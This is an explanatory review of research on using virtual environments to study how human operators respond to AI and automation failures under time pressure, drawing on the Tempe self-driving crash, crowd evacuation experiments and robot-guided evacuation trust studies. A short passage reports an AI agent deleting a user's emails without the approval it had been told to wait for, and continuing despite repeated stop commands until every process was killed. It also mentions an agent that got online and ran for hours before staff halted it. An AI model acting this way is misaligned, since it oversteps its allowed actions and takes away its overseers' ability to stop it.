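# Immersive virtual environments for studying how human operators respond to AI failures under time pressure

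## The problem of observing operators when AI fails

An immersive virtual environment is a computer-generated three-dimensional space seen in first person, on a desktop screen or in a headset. Researchers use these environments to study how people behave in emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage. Much of this work concerns evacuation, including the crowd experiments of Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues. The same method might also work for studying operators, the people who supervise an AI or automated system and can accept, check, correct or stop what it does. For an operator, an emergency is a system failure that leaves little time to respond.

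On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data. The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classed her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the classification switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each switch discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber, worried about false alarms, had designed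 the car to hold off braking for one second at that point, and the car gave no alert during that second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down for about five seconds and had raised her eyes roughly one second before the collision. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit and killed the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

Uber's design relied on the operator to step in when the software could not avoid a crash. She could respond to the car's behavior in four ways, which leave very different evidence.

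| Response | What it would mean in the Tempe car | Trace in the control data |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Letting the car drive on, in the belief that it is behaving correctly | None |
| Check | Looking at the road and comparing it with what the car is doing | None, though a camera inside the car could record the glance |
| Override | Braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a red knob, each of which takes control from the software at once | The time and type of the action |
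| Ignore | Giving no response, by choice or because the operator noticed nothing | None |

An observer cannot tell accepting from ignoring, because the difference lies in what the operator noticed and believed. Checking the AI was also hard. While the car moved, the tablet beside the operator showed the route and the car's movement, so she had to watch the road to catch the AI misjudging a pedestrian.

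About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same drive, the car alerted the operator that the software was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. She missed the later failure, which came without an alert. Two events involving one person prove little, but a researcher would like to repeat the comparison many times with many people.

### Why such moments are hard to study

AI failures are rare. Uber's test cars had driven the route of the Tempe crash about 50,000 times, and the operator in that crash had completed it 73 times with the software in control. Apart from the Tempe crash, Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car.

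The rarity of failures also changes how operators behave. The NTSB attributes the operator's long distraction to automation complacency, the decline in monitoring that sets in when a system nearly always works. The board cites research that found people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. An experimenter who saves time by making the system fail every few minutes may therefore study people who are more alert than operators on the road.

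When a failure does happen, the records are incomplete. Uber's car was unusually well instrumented, with a camera facing the operator, and investigators worked out that she had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. She told them she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contained no alert or entry from those moments, and her phone records showed a television programme streaming. The pedestrian appears in the forward video only about two seconds before impact, yet investigators who went to the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than the recording suggests. Nothing in the car recorded what the operator believed. She may have judged, after 73 uneventful runs, that the car could handle this road, or she may have stopped thinking about it at all.

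The board also estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, based on the shape of the road, the lighting, the sight lines and braking tests. The estimate does not show how many attentive people would have made good use of that time after 19 minutes of watching a car drive itself.

Engineers could recreate the event to test the car. Volvo, which built the vehicle, simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk. It found that its factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during self-driving, would have avoided the collision in 17 of them. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scene on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. Recreating the event to study how operators respond is much harder, because it requires many people who do not know that a failure is coming and, on a public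 road, a real pedestrian.

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes a general dilemma in trust research: researchers have to put people at risk while keeping the potential for harm low, and participants have to believe in the risk and care about what they might lose. Better instruments on real systems would only partly help. After the crash, Uber fitted cameras that alert operators who look away from the road for several seconds. These cameras record gaze more fully, but researchers would still have to wait for failures and could not change one condition while holding the others constant.

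### Why the question matters in 2026

Supervising software used to be the work of a fairly small group, such as pilots, plant operators and test drivers. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, have spread it to ordinary office work. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which the share of interactions where users handed a whole task to its coding agent rose from 27 per cent in January 2025 to 39 per cent that August. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents departing from what users expected, and then questioned 73 experienced users. These users considered the failures they rated most severe to be the hardest to notice, though the study did not test whether they would have noticed them. When asked to recall failures unprompted, participants often forgot whole types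 that they had met, which is a reason not to rely on memory in place of observation.

One such failure, in February 2026, left a minute-by-minute record. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent had handled a test inbox well for weeks and had gained her trust on small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was far larger. Its size triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its working history to save space, and her instruction to wait was lost. The messages that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog show Yue asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. It kept deleting emails until she ran to the computer and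 killed every process on the machine, according to her message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. An experiment modelled on this case would have to record override attempts separately from successful overrides.

Incidents of this kind can also last much longer than a car crash. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that staff acknowledged an alert within three minutes but didn't manually end the run until about two and a half hours after the alert.

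Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal by the software developer Boris Tane to let AI agents respond first to faults in online services and call a human only for problems they cannot solve. Tane expects that most teams will not do this. On teams that did, the operator would join late, on the hardest cases, and would start from evidence the agent had assembled.

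European law is based on the assumption that people can do this job. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include remote biometric identification. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Finally, they must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. These requirements include all four responses from the Tempe car in some form, though ignoring appears only as a deliberate act, "disregard".

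These requirements are not yet binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the original date as 2 August 2026. Most systems on the market before the new dates will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

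The delay leaves time to find out whether the oversight the Act describes works under pressure, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers' duties and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The Tempe crash fits that criticism fairly well. Uber had trained its operator for three weeks, and its rules required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel. But it had removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash, and its supervisors rarely watched the videos recorded inside them.

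### What an experiment would have to capture

Here, an AI failure is a wrong output, a wrong action, a missed event or a silent loss of function in the system under supervision. Time pressure means that the operator has less time to respond than they would otherwise take. A virtual environment can create both without putting pedestrians at risk. Whether participants react as they would on a real road depends partly on presence, the feeling that they are in the virtual place and that its events are really happening. Presence is a state of the participant, so an expensive headset does not guarantee it.

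Robinette and colleagues start from Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an output without checking it. Either can occur without the other. For example, a clerk who doubts a program's figures may still pass them on because checking them would take all afternoon. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its performance warrants, so identifying it requires knowing how well the system performs. Yue's confidence was reasonable for the test inbox but too high for the real one. Researchers have several questionnaires and behavioural measures for these concepts.

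A simulation can also go wrong as evidence, in ways that the following terms help to keep apart.

Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what the researcher intends to measure. Suppose an experimenter treats a slow press of a virtual stop button as a sign of trust in the AI. If participants are slow because they cannot find the button, the delay reflects the panel's layout rather than their trust. Similarly, a virtual fire meant to represent danger does not threaten participants who find it funny. Researchers guard against this with a manipulation check, which tests whether a condition had its intended effect.

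Relative validity means that an effect has the same direction in the simulation as in reality, and that the conditions rank in roughly the same order. Suppose operators in a virtual control room take four seconds to stop a faulty system when an alarm sounds and eight when it does not, while operators in the real room take six and eleven. The times differ, but the alarm speeds up the response in both rooms, so a manager could use the simulation to decide whether to install it.

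A simulation has absolute validity for a measure when it produces the same values as the real setting. For example, drivers might take an average of three seconds to take over from a failing car both in a headset and on the road. An engineer deciding how much warning a car should give needs this stronger kind of validity. In Tempe the whole margin was two to four seconds, so a simulation that was off by two seconds could have made a hopeless design look acceptable.

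### Evacuees and operators

In experiments on emergency guidance, an evacuee can follow or refuse the guidance but, unlike an operator, has no control over the system that gives it. Robinette and colleagues, who studied whether people would let a robot lead them out of a virtual maze, consider this difference significant. Their evacuee cannot affect the robot and must choose between its instructions and personal intuition. They contrast this with earlier experiments on when users interrupt a robot that is working by itself.

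Operators and evacuees both have to decide quickly, on incomplete information, about a machine that may be wrong. An evacuee who follows a robot is like an operator who accepts an AI's output, and looking around for an exit sign is like checking that output. But an evacuee has no equivalent of overriding, because walking away doesn't stop the robot from guiding anyone else who follows it.

Evacuees and operators also differ in their experience with the system and in who is at risk. Evacuees may never have encountered a rescue robot, whereas an operator may have watched the same system work for months, which is how complacency develops. An evacuee's own safety is at stake, but in Tempe the operator was uninjured and a stranger died.

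Operators are also held accountable for the outcome. By law, the NTSB does not assign blame, but it named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. People who expect to explain their decisions afterwards may check more, or may hesitate to overrule a machine that is usually right. An experiment that only lets participants follow a robot or leave it cannot show which of these happens, even if its virtual fire is convincing.

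## What the crowd evacuation experiments showed

In *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment*, Moussaïd, Kapadia and colleagues (2016) had groups of real people escape from a virtual building because detailed records of deadly crowd crushes are scarce. They describe the method as "an ethical, cost-efficient, yet accurate platform", but they tested only its accuracy, and only for calm tasks.

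The researchers ran two sessions in 2014, each with 36 people. Participants sat in separate cubicles, wore headphones and moved with a mouse and keyboard. They saw the virtual space in first person on a desktop computer screen, without a headset. Every other figure they met was controlled by another participant in the laboratory, whereas earlier virtual evacuations had mostly left other people out or put one person among computer-controlled figures. All the virtual bodies had the same size and top walking speed. After about 40 minutes of training, participants earned points that were converted into a payment of 20 to 50 Swiss francs, and they lost a point for each collision.

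### Corridors and doorways

The first two studies repeated earlier real-world experiments. In Study 1, pairs of participants walked towards each other in a virtual corridor 1.8 metres wide and tried not to collide. Eighteen pairs did this at once, each in its own copy of the corridor, so the team collected 561 passings in about ten minutes. Participants passed on the right in over 95 per cent of them, compared with 81 per cent in the real corridor. Moussaïd and colleagues do not treat the difference as an error, since the real experiment took place in France and the virtual one in Switzerland. Repetition may also have widened the difference, because each participant walked the corridor about 31 times with changing partners, which is enough for a group to settle on a side.

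In Study 2, all 36 people left a room through an opening between 60 and 150 centimetres wide. The number of people getting through per second rose roughly linearly with width, as in reality, but less steeply. Each extra metre added 1.04 people per second in the virtual room and 1.29 in the real one. For an opening one metre wide, the fitted lines give about 1.3 people per second in the virtual room and 1.7 in the real one, a shortfall of about a quarter. The authors suspect that differences in walking speed and small delays in the keyboard controls caused the shortfall.

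The doorway therefore has good relative validity and poor absolute validity. An architect could use it to choose between two doors, but not to work out how long a building takes to empty. The team also discarded two of the 14 runs because some participants deliberately blocked the doorway.

### Fire and a 50-second limit

Study 3 used a larger building with four possible exits, only one of which opened in each run. The share of participants who saw an arrow pointing to the working exit ranged from none to all, depending on the run. Participants knew that others might have this information but could not tell who did, so following someone was reasonable but risky.

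| | Calm condition | Stressful condition |
|---|---|---|
| Order | First 10 runs | Next 12 runs |
| Time limit | None | 50 seconds, enough to try one exit but not a second |
| Points | Gain 50 for escaping | Lose 100 for failing to escape, gain nothing for success |
| Surroundings | No fire or alarm | Dim light, flashing red lights, an alarm, fire at the blocked exits |
| Crowd density | Below 2 people per square metre | Up to 5 people per square metre |

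A real crowd at five people per square metre is dense enough to cause injuries. Crowding was worst at points where participants had to choose a direction, around the exit, and in dead ends where people coming back from a blocked door ran into those still arriving. Participants kept their distance in the calm runs to avoid the collision penalty, but accepted it in the stressful runs, losing an average of 26 points per run to collisions and 36 to failed escapes.

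Participants lost one point for a collision and 100 for failing to get out, so pushing through the crowd made sense even for someone who felt no panic. This suggests a simpler explanation for what Moussaïd and colleagues describe as "realistic panic movements". They note that the payments and the separate cubicles may have made participants more competitive. In real emergencies, people who feel that they belong to the same group tend to cooperate.

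### Why the crowd herded

Participants in the stressful runs also bunched into the same branch of the building. To measure this, the team defined the herding level at time t as

H(t) = p_maj(t) − p_min(t)

Here p_maj(t) is the share of uninformed participants who have so far taken the branch where most people end up, and p_min(t) is the share who have taken the other one. Suppose most people end up on the left. If 40 per cent have gone left so far and 35 per cent right, H is 0.05. If 90 per cent have gone left and nobody has gone right, H is 0.9. In the calm runs H stayed near zero for about 45 seconds, then rose as people who had picked the wrong branch came back and took the other. In the stressful runs it approached 1 early on.

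An obvious explanation is that people under stress imitate each other more. The team checked this by estimating how each person's choice depended on what the crowd was doing. Their social signal, S, adds up the sideways movement of everyone in the main corridor. It is large and positive when many people are heading right, and close to zero when the corridor is nearly empty or people are moving both ways. The probability that a participant turns right is then

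f(S) = 1 / (1 + e^(aS + b))

The value of a determines how strongly the choice depends on the crowd, and b measures any bias towards one side when the crowd gives no direction. The dependence on the crowd was nearly the same in both conditions, with a at −0.59 in the calm runs and −0.66 in the stressful ones. At a signal of 5, the chance of following the crowd is 95 per cent on the calm curve and 92 per cent on the stressful one.

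The signal differed much more. In the calm runs it was below 5 in three quarters of decisions, but in the stressful runs it reached 35. People stood closer together and had many neighbours heading the same way, so the same individual tendency to imitate produced a much more uniform crowd. Moussaïd and colleagues conclude that crowding caused the herding, rather than a stronger urge to imitate.

Similarly, operators may accept more of an AI's output under a deadline only because they have less chance to check it.

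However, the evidence for this conclusion is incomplete. The team tested whether the calm and stressful curves correlated more closely than random data would. They did, but so would any two curves that rise from left to right, even if one were twice as steep as the other. To claim that stress made no difference, a researcher has to state how large a difference would matter and then show that the real one is smaller.

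The curves also differ when the crowd gives no signal. In that case, the published values of b (0.03 and 0.80) imply a 49 per cent chance of turning right in the calm runs and 31 per cent in the stressful ones. A shared tendency to turn left would make people go the same way without any imitation, and this would appear in the data as a strong social signal.

A better test would vary the size of the moving crowd and the level of threat separately. Ríos and Pelechano came close in *Follower behavior under stress in immersive VR*. They put 47 people in headsets, each alone in a virtual train station with over a hundred computer-controlled figures. When an alarm went off, none, half or all of the figures ran for the least obvious exit, and about half of the participants also saw a train on fire. More participants followed when more figures ran, while the fire made little difference. This fits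 the crowding explanation, but each combination had only six to nine participants. The alarm sounded for everybody, so the study had no calm condition.

### What the stressful condition leaves open

The corridor and doorway tasks, both calm, had real-world counterparts, but the stressful evacuation did not, so the team could not compare virtual and real behaviour under threat. *What causes mass panic in emergency situations?*, a Max Planck Society press release about the study, nonetheless reports the team's broader claim that behaviour in virtual environments is consistent with real life.

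The design also makes it impossible to tell which part of the stressful condition mattered. The deadline, the threatened loss and the scenery all changed at once, so the deadline alone might have produced the crowding. The calm block always came first, so participants had already been through ten evacuations before their first fire. The authors looked for signs of habituation and found none, but because the same 36 people took part in all 22 runs, they say they cannot completely rule out effects peculiar to this group.

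The authors also report no direct measure of stress, such as heart rate or an anxiety questionnaire, which could have served as a manipulation check.

### The claims about ethics and cost

Moussaïd and colleagues write that their approach "resolves safety and ethical issues", but this is broader than what they demonstrated, which is that virtual bodies can pack together at five per square metre without crushing anyone. They had the laboratory's approval and participants' informed consent, but they do not report asking participants about distress. The claim also becomes harder to defend as the method improves, because a virtual fire that frightens people as much as a real one is no longer obviously harmless.

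The best evidence on cost is the speed of Study 1, which produced 561 passings in ten minutes. The authors give no budget for the virtual experiments or for the physical experiments they repeated. They concede that groups too large for the computer laboratory are still as hard to organise as in real life, since everyone has to turn up in person. A study of one operator at a time would avoid that problem.

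### The same alarm in a real room and a virtual one

In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, Kinateder and Warren (2016) compared real and virtual behavior in a situation closer to an emergency. They tested 150 people, half in a real laboratory at Brown University and half in a headset showing a copy of the same room. Participants believed the study was about visual attention and head movement. Ten minutes into a dull picture-matching task, a fire alarm went off. A third of the participants were alone. The others were with an accomplice of the researchers, or a virtual figure modelled on one, who either walked out or glanced at the alarm and carried on with the task.

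The companion's behaviour strongly affected whether people left. Across both rooms, 38 of 50 people left when the companion did, 26 of 50 left when they were alone, and 9 of 50 left when the companion ignored the alarm. The pattern was similar in the real and virtual rooms, which is evidence of relative validity, but 43 of 75 people left the real room and only 30 of 75 left the virtual one. A companion who left had about as much effect in the virtual room as in the real one, but a companion who stayed had less effect in the virtual room. A researcher therefore could not correct for the difference by scaling up all the virtual results by the same amount.

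The questionnaire afterwards suggests one reason for the gap. Among headset participants, 68 per cent thought the alarm was part of the experiment, compared with 20 per cent of those in the real room. Headset participants also rated their risk lower. Yet about nine in ten people in each group called the alarm realistic or very realistic, so asking only about realism would not have revealed how differently the two groups understood it.

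Kinateder and Warren point out that anyone who mistook the virtual alarm for a real one should have taken off the headset and left the building, which nobody did. Those who walked to the virtual door presumably knew that it was a simulation but responded as if the situation were real.

This kind of suspicion probably made the evacuees less responsive. Like frequent failures, it could instead make operators more alert than they are on an ordinary shift.

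Kinateder and Warren compared a false alarm in virtual reality with one in a real room. There was no fire in the real room, but most participants believed the alarm.

### Later comparisons with physical evacuations

More recent work suggests that people's choices carry over between settings better than their movements do. Azad, Hoogendoorn and Feng (2026), in *Differentiating XR technologies to study pedestrian behaviour during fire evacuations*, had participants evacuate in virtual, augmented and mixed reality and in a physical setting. Augmented and mixed reality combine virtual objects with a view of the real surroundings. Tactical behaviour, such as the choice of route or exit, was consistent across the three technologies. Operational behaviour, such as how people walk and avoid obstacles, differed significantly. Mixed reality was best at producing an emergency response.

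Earlier, Feng, Duives and Hoogendoorn reported in *Using virtual reality to study pedestrian exit choice behaviour during evacuations* (2021) that people chose exits similarly in a field experiment and with a simple smartphone headset. If operators show the same difference between choices and timing, a virtual experiment would be a better guide to whether they override an AI than to how long they take.

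Shipman, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms*, tried to get closer to real fear by staging a knife attack. They tested 80 people in a sports hall and 55 in a headset version of it. Participants expected £40, or only £5 if they failed the experiment. After some distracting tasks, an aggressor came in shouting that anyone he touched would lose the money, and then chased them. The virtual figures followed paths the researchers had recorded in the hall. The researchers used a test designed to show equivalence, which the crowd study lacked, and found that participants' anxiety scores afterwards were equivalent in the two versions.

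Participants' behaviour matched less well between the hall and the headset. Each additional person who had already reacted multiplied the odds that a participant would move by about 1.8 in the hall and 2.3 in the headset. Social influence was stronger in the virtual version, whereas Kinateder and Warren had found a passive companion's influence weaker in virtual reality. Women were also less likely than men to move in the hall but more likely to move in the headset, and the authors cannot explain why. This reversal is a failure of relative validity, although most other predictors of movement worked the same way in both versions.

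The physical attack was a staged chase for money, and Shipman and colleagues accept that their results leave open how people behave in extreme danger, a question they think may be impossible to settle. In one attempt, Silvia Arias and colleagues recreated the 1980 MGM Grand hotel fire in virtual reality. According to Shipman and colleagues, participants did much the same things as a survivor of the real fire, but not with the same frequency. This comparison is weak evidence because it relies on only one survivor. Arias wrote in *Application of Virtual Reality in the study of Human Behavior in Fire* (2021) that virtual fire experiments had not yet been systematically validated.

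### When people follow a virtual crowd

The crowd study used desktop screens, and the choice of display may affect how much people follow others. In *Comparative analysis of fire evacuation decision-making in immersive vs. non-immersive virtual reality*, Zhang, Paes and colleagues (2025) had 86 people escape a virtual meeting room in a headset and 60 on a laptop. Exit choices differed significantly in only one of eight scenarios. But when the researchers estimated the effect of each factor, ten computer-controlled figures at an exit made the odds of choosing it almost four times as high in the headset, while figures had no detectable effect on the laptop. Smoke put people off in both versions, but far more strongly in the headset.

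The headset group took part in 2019 and the laptop group in 2021, so the difference may partly reflect who took part. The experiment also had no physical version of the room, so it could not show which display came closer to reality. Participants in the study by Moussaïd and colleagues readily followed each other on desktop screens, possibly because their neighbours were real people who might know the way out.

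Recent studies disagree about how strongly a crowd influences people's choices. Sigalou, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Determining social mechanisms for sequential decision-making in a virtual pedestrian route choice*, analysed the choices of 382 people who watched an online video of 11 figures taking one of two exits in turn. Participants tended to side with the majority, and the latest figure's choice had little extra influence. But when the majority was largest, at seven to four, participants' choices did not differ significantly from chance. This fits poorly with the crowding explanation, in which more people should have a stronger influence, though watching a short video is very different from pushing through a corridor.

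In *Evacuating in Virtual Reality* (Terfurth, Burkard and Gerhold, 2025), 20 people in headsets evacuated a virtual music festival where 80 per cent of the virtual visitors used the same exit. Thirteen participants also used that exit, but in so small a group this could easily be chance. Participants' stress ratings before and after the evacuation showed no clear pattern, and some said they would have panicked in a real evacuation but felt no panic in the virtual one. The 84 participants in *Human Decision-Making in Crowds in a Virtual Flood Scenario* tended to follow virtual crowds even into floodwater.

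Harris, Chakraborty and Srinivasan (2023), in *Use of immersive virtual reality-based experiments to study tactical decision-making*, found nearly the opposite with 61 people in headsets. Their virtual crowd slightly repelled participants from an exit. The layout may explain much of this. In the burning building of Study 3, participants did not know which exit worked, but a neighbour might have known. In Harris and colleagues' room, both exits were in plain view, so following the crowd mainly meant queueing.

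## From following a robot to overseeing a machine

In the crowd experiments, people followed neighbours who might have known the way out. Another line of research replaces the neighbour with a robot, so that following it suggests trust in a machine. Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner began this work at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Wagner has continued it at Pennsylvania State University, partly with Colin Holbrook of the University of California, Merced. Participants in the early studies could only follow a robot or refuse. In some later studies, they make the final decision themselves after an AI advises them, which is closer to what an operator does.

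### Two mazes on a screen

Robinette and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them escape a maze of office corridors. Participants saw the maze in first person on their own computer screens and moved with the arrow keys. Each played two rounds in different mazes and chose before each round whether a robot would guide them. In the first round, the robot went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, wandered for 90 seconds before finding it, or drove to a corner with no exit and stopped. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people would choose the robot again.

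The team picked these two failures because participants could recognise them. It dropped two others after pilot tests. In one, the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. In the other, the robot kept driving into a wall, and participants did not understand that it had failed. The mazes therefore show how people treat a robot after they notice it has failed, whereas the operator in Tempe did not notice the failure in time.

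In the first experiment, 106 participants could earn a one-dollar bonus by finding the exit within 30 seconds. After that the bonus shrank, reaching zero at 90 seconds. In the first round, 85 per cent chose the robot. Among those whose robot failed, self-reported trust fell by 53 per cent, yet 42 of 60 chose it again. Among those whose robot worked, 25 of 30 chose it again, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

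Of the 42 who went back to a failed robot, 20 said that they had not trusted it or that trust had played no part. Twelve of those 20 said they were curious. They relied on the robot without trusting it, but curiosity would probably not lead people to do so in an emergency. The timing of the trust question may also have made the gap between trust and use look wider. Participants reported their trust only after the second round, in which the robot always performed as it had in the first. Someone who had trusted the robot when choosing it, and had then watched it fail again, might well have denied trusting it.

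In the second experiment, the stake was survival instead of money. The 129 participants read that the study was about how people leave buildings in emergencies, and that they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds. A countdown ran in the middle of the screen. This time 70 per cent chose the robot at first, and several of those who refused wrote that they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. After a failure, 31 of 60 chose the robot again, compared with 29 of 30 after a success. Self-reported trust again fell by 53 per cent, so this time both trust and use dropped.

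Robinette and colleagues conclude that money may be a poor stand-in for danger in research on trust, but their two experiments also differed in other ways. The robot in the second experiment had waving arms and a sign marking it as an emergency guide, and its failures were more serious. A robot that needed 90 seconds could not save anyone in a 60-second round. The robot that stopped in a corner did so after about 30 seconds and at least 30 seconds from the exit, so people who followed it had almost no chance of getting out in time. In the first experiment, the same behaviour cost participants at most a dollar. People may have abandoned the robot in the second experiment because its failures were worse, whether or not they felt in danger.

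### A mock fire in a real building

After the maze experiments, the same group staged an emergency with a physical robot and got a very different result, though it published this later work first. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), 26 people each followed a robot on an ordinary errand before an alarm went off and artificial smoke appeared. According to CBS News, the errand was to fill in a survey about robots and read a magazine article, and an experimenter secretly steered the robot. The robot had performed badly on the way for half of the participants. When the alarm sounded, it lit up with red lights and pointed its arms towards a route at the back of the building, away from a doorway with exit signs.

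All 26 participants followed the robot. In *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor that the team had expected some people to trust the robot, but not everyone. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between the maze and the building. Thirteen people in the building had seen the robot perform badly, and all 13 followed it. If each had been only as likely to do so as participants in the survival maze, this would happen about once in 5,000 tries. At the higher rate of the bonus maze it would happen about once in 100. (A result of 26 out of 26 is still compatible with a true rate of about 87 per cent.)

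It is tempting to conclude that people trust real robots more than virtual ones, but the two procedures differed in several other ways.

| | Survival maze | Mock fire |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot had failed at | Finding the exit in an emergency | Leading the participant to a room on an ordinary errand |
| Cost of that failure | "Death" in the game | A little lost time |
| What participants expected | An emergency, with a robot that might guide badly | A survey and some reading |
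| How they chose | By selecting an option before the round | By walking, with the robot in front of them |
| Known way out | None | The door they had come in by |
| Where they were | At their own computers | In an unfamiliar building, with the researchers running the session |

The first difference may matter most. The maze robot failed at the same job it then offered to do again. In the building, a participant could reasonably think the robot was bad at finding rooms but that guiding people out of a fire was a separate function, especially once it lit up and displayed its emergency sign. How participants made the choice probably mattered too, because a menu makes refusing as easy as accepting, while a person in a smoky corridor has to turn away from a machine that is already giving directions.

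Knowing a way out should have made it easier for people in the building to refuse the robot, so this knowledge cannot explain why everyone followed.

Participants in the building may also have assumed that the researchers would not let a robot lead them into a fire, in which case they trusted the researchers more than the robot. One person in the bonus maze similarly wrote that they trusted the programmers and not the robot. Robinette and colleagues do not claim to know which setting is closer to a real emergency, since both are hard to make realistic.

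### The same evacuation in a headset

In his 2021 review *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner argued that researchers cannot assume that simulated evacuations predict behaviour in real ones. He saw a use for simulations, but wanted experiments with real robots to support them. The obvious way to do this is to run the same procedure in simulation and with a real robot.

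*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2025) replicated a robot-guided evacuation experiment in virtual reality. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plan before they collected the data. In matched physical and virtual environments, participants followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to guide them to a distant, unfamiliar exit, although they knew of closer ones. Exit choice, evacuation time and trust in the robot corresponded closely between the two environments. Models of evacuee movement built from the virtual data predicted people's positions in the real building with a mean error of 0.42 centimetres.

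This is the most direct evidence that a headset can substitute for a physical building when a robot gives the directions. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people followed the robot, and a physical study with a very similar design gives some indication. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning 112 participants, while a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. They found that 95 per cent followed it.

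If following was about as common in the replicated experiment, the virtual version could easily match it on exit choice. It only had to make nearly everyone follow, and people might do that out of politeness, curiosity or a belief that the simulation was meant to be played that way. Matching a real experiment is a harder test when its result falls in the middle of the scale. When Kinateder and Warren sounded their alarm, many people stayed put in both rooms, so a difference between real and virtual could appear. If an overwhelming alarm had driven nearly everyone out of the real room, the virtual room might have produced the same result.

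Evacuation time and movement have no such ceiling, but people who follow a robot take roughly its path at roughly its speed. Two environments with the same robot behaviour would therefore produce similar times and paths even if participants felt quite differently about the danger. This problem affects the trust ratings less.

The replication also does not settle whether people forgive a robot they have seen fail, the question on which the maze and mock-fire experiments disagreed. The procedure described in its abstract includes no robot mistake before the alarm. The robot's advice was poor only in that it passed over nearer exits. There can be good reasons to avoid a nearer exit, such as crowding or smoke, and participants may have assumed that the robot's directions were based on one.

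Not every experiment has found near-universal following of robots. Wagner's review describes a physical evacuation experiment by Boukas and colleagues, who were outside his own group, in which the robot influenced about 12 per cent of evacuees to follow its guidance. Such differences may depend partly on what other people do and what the robot tells participants. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated emergency in which the robot's directions conflicted with the movement of a crowd of animated figures. People followed the robot more often when it gave an explanation.

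### A robot guide during a shooting

Fire alarms are familiar, and many people have learned not to take them seriously. Wagner and Holbrook's groups wanted a stronger threat than they could stage in a building. As they explain in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022), a convincing emergency in a real building could hurt participants who panic, and an ethics board has to approve it. They therefore simulated two emergencies in a virtual environment, a fast-spreading fire and an armed attack.

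*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the attack. A physical robot first explains the task, which is supposedly to give feedback on new campus buildings. The participant then sits in a swivel chair, puts on a headset and walks by sliding their feet in special shoes. The simulation opens in a copy of the same room, with the robot in the same place, and a virtual lift takes the participant to the first building.

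Participants face no danger in that building. The robot gives a tour, tells them they may go anywhere, and follows them while they explore for two minutes. Later it asks them to lead the way out by any exit they like. These steps address the objection that people follow a virtual robot only because they think the simulation requires it. Before the danger starts, participants have already explored without the robot's guidance and left a building by an exit they chose.

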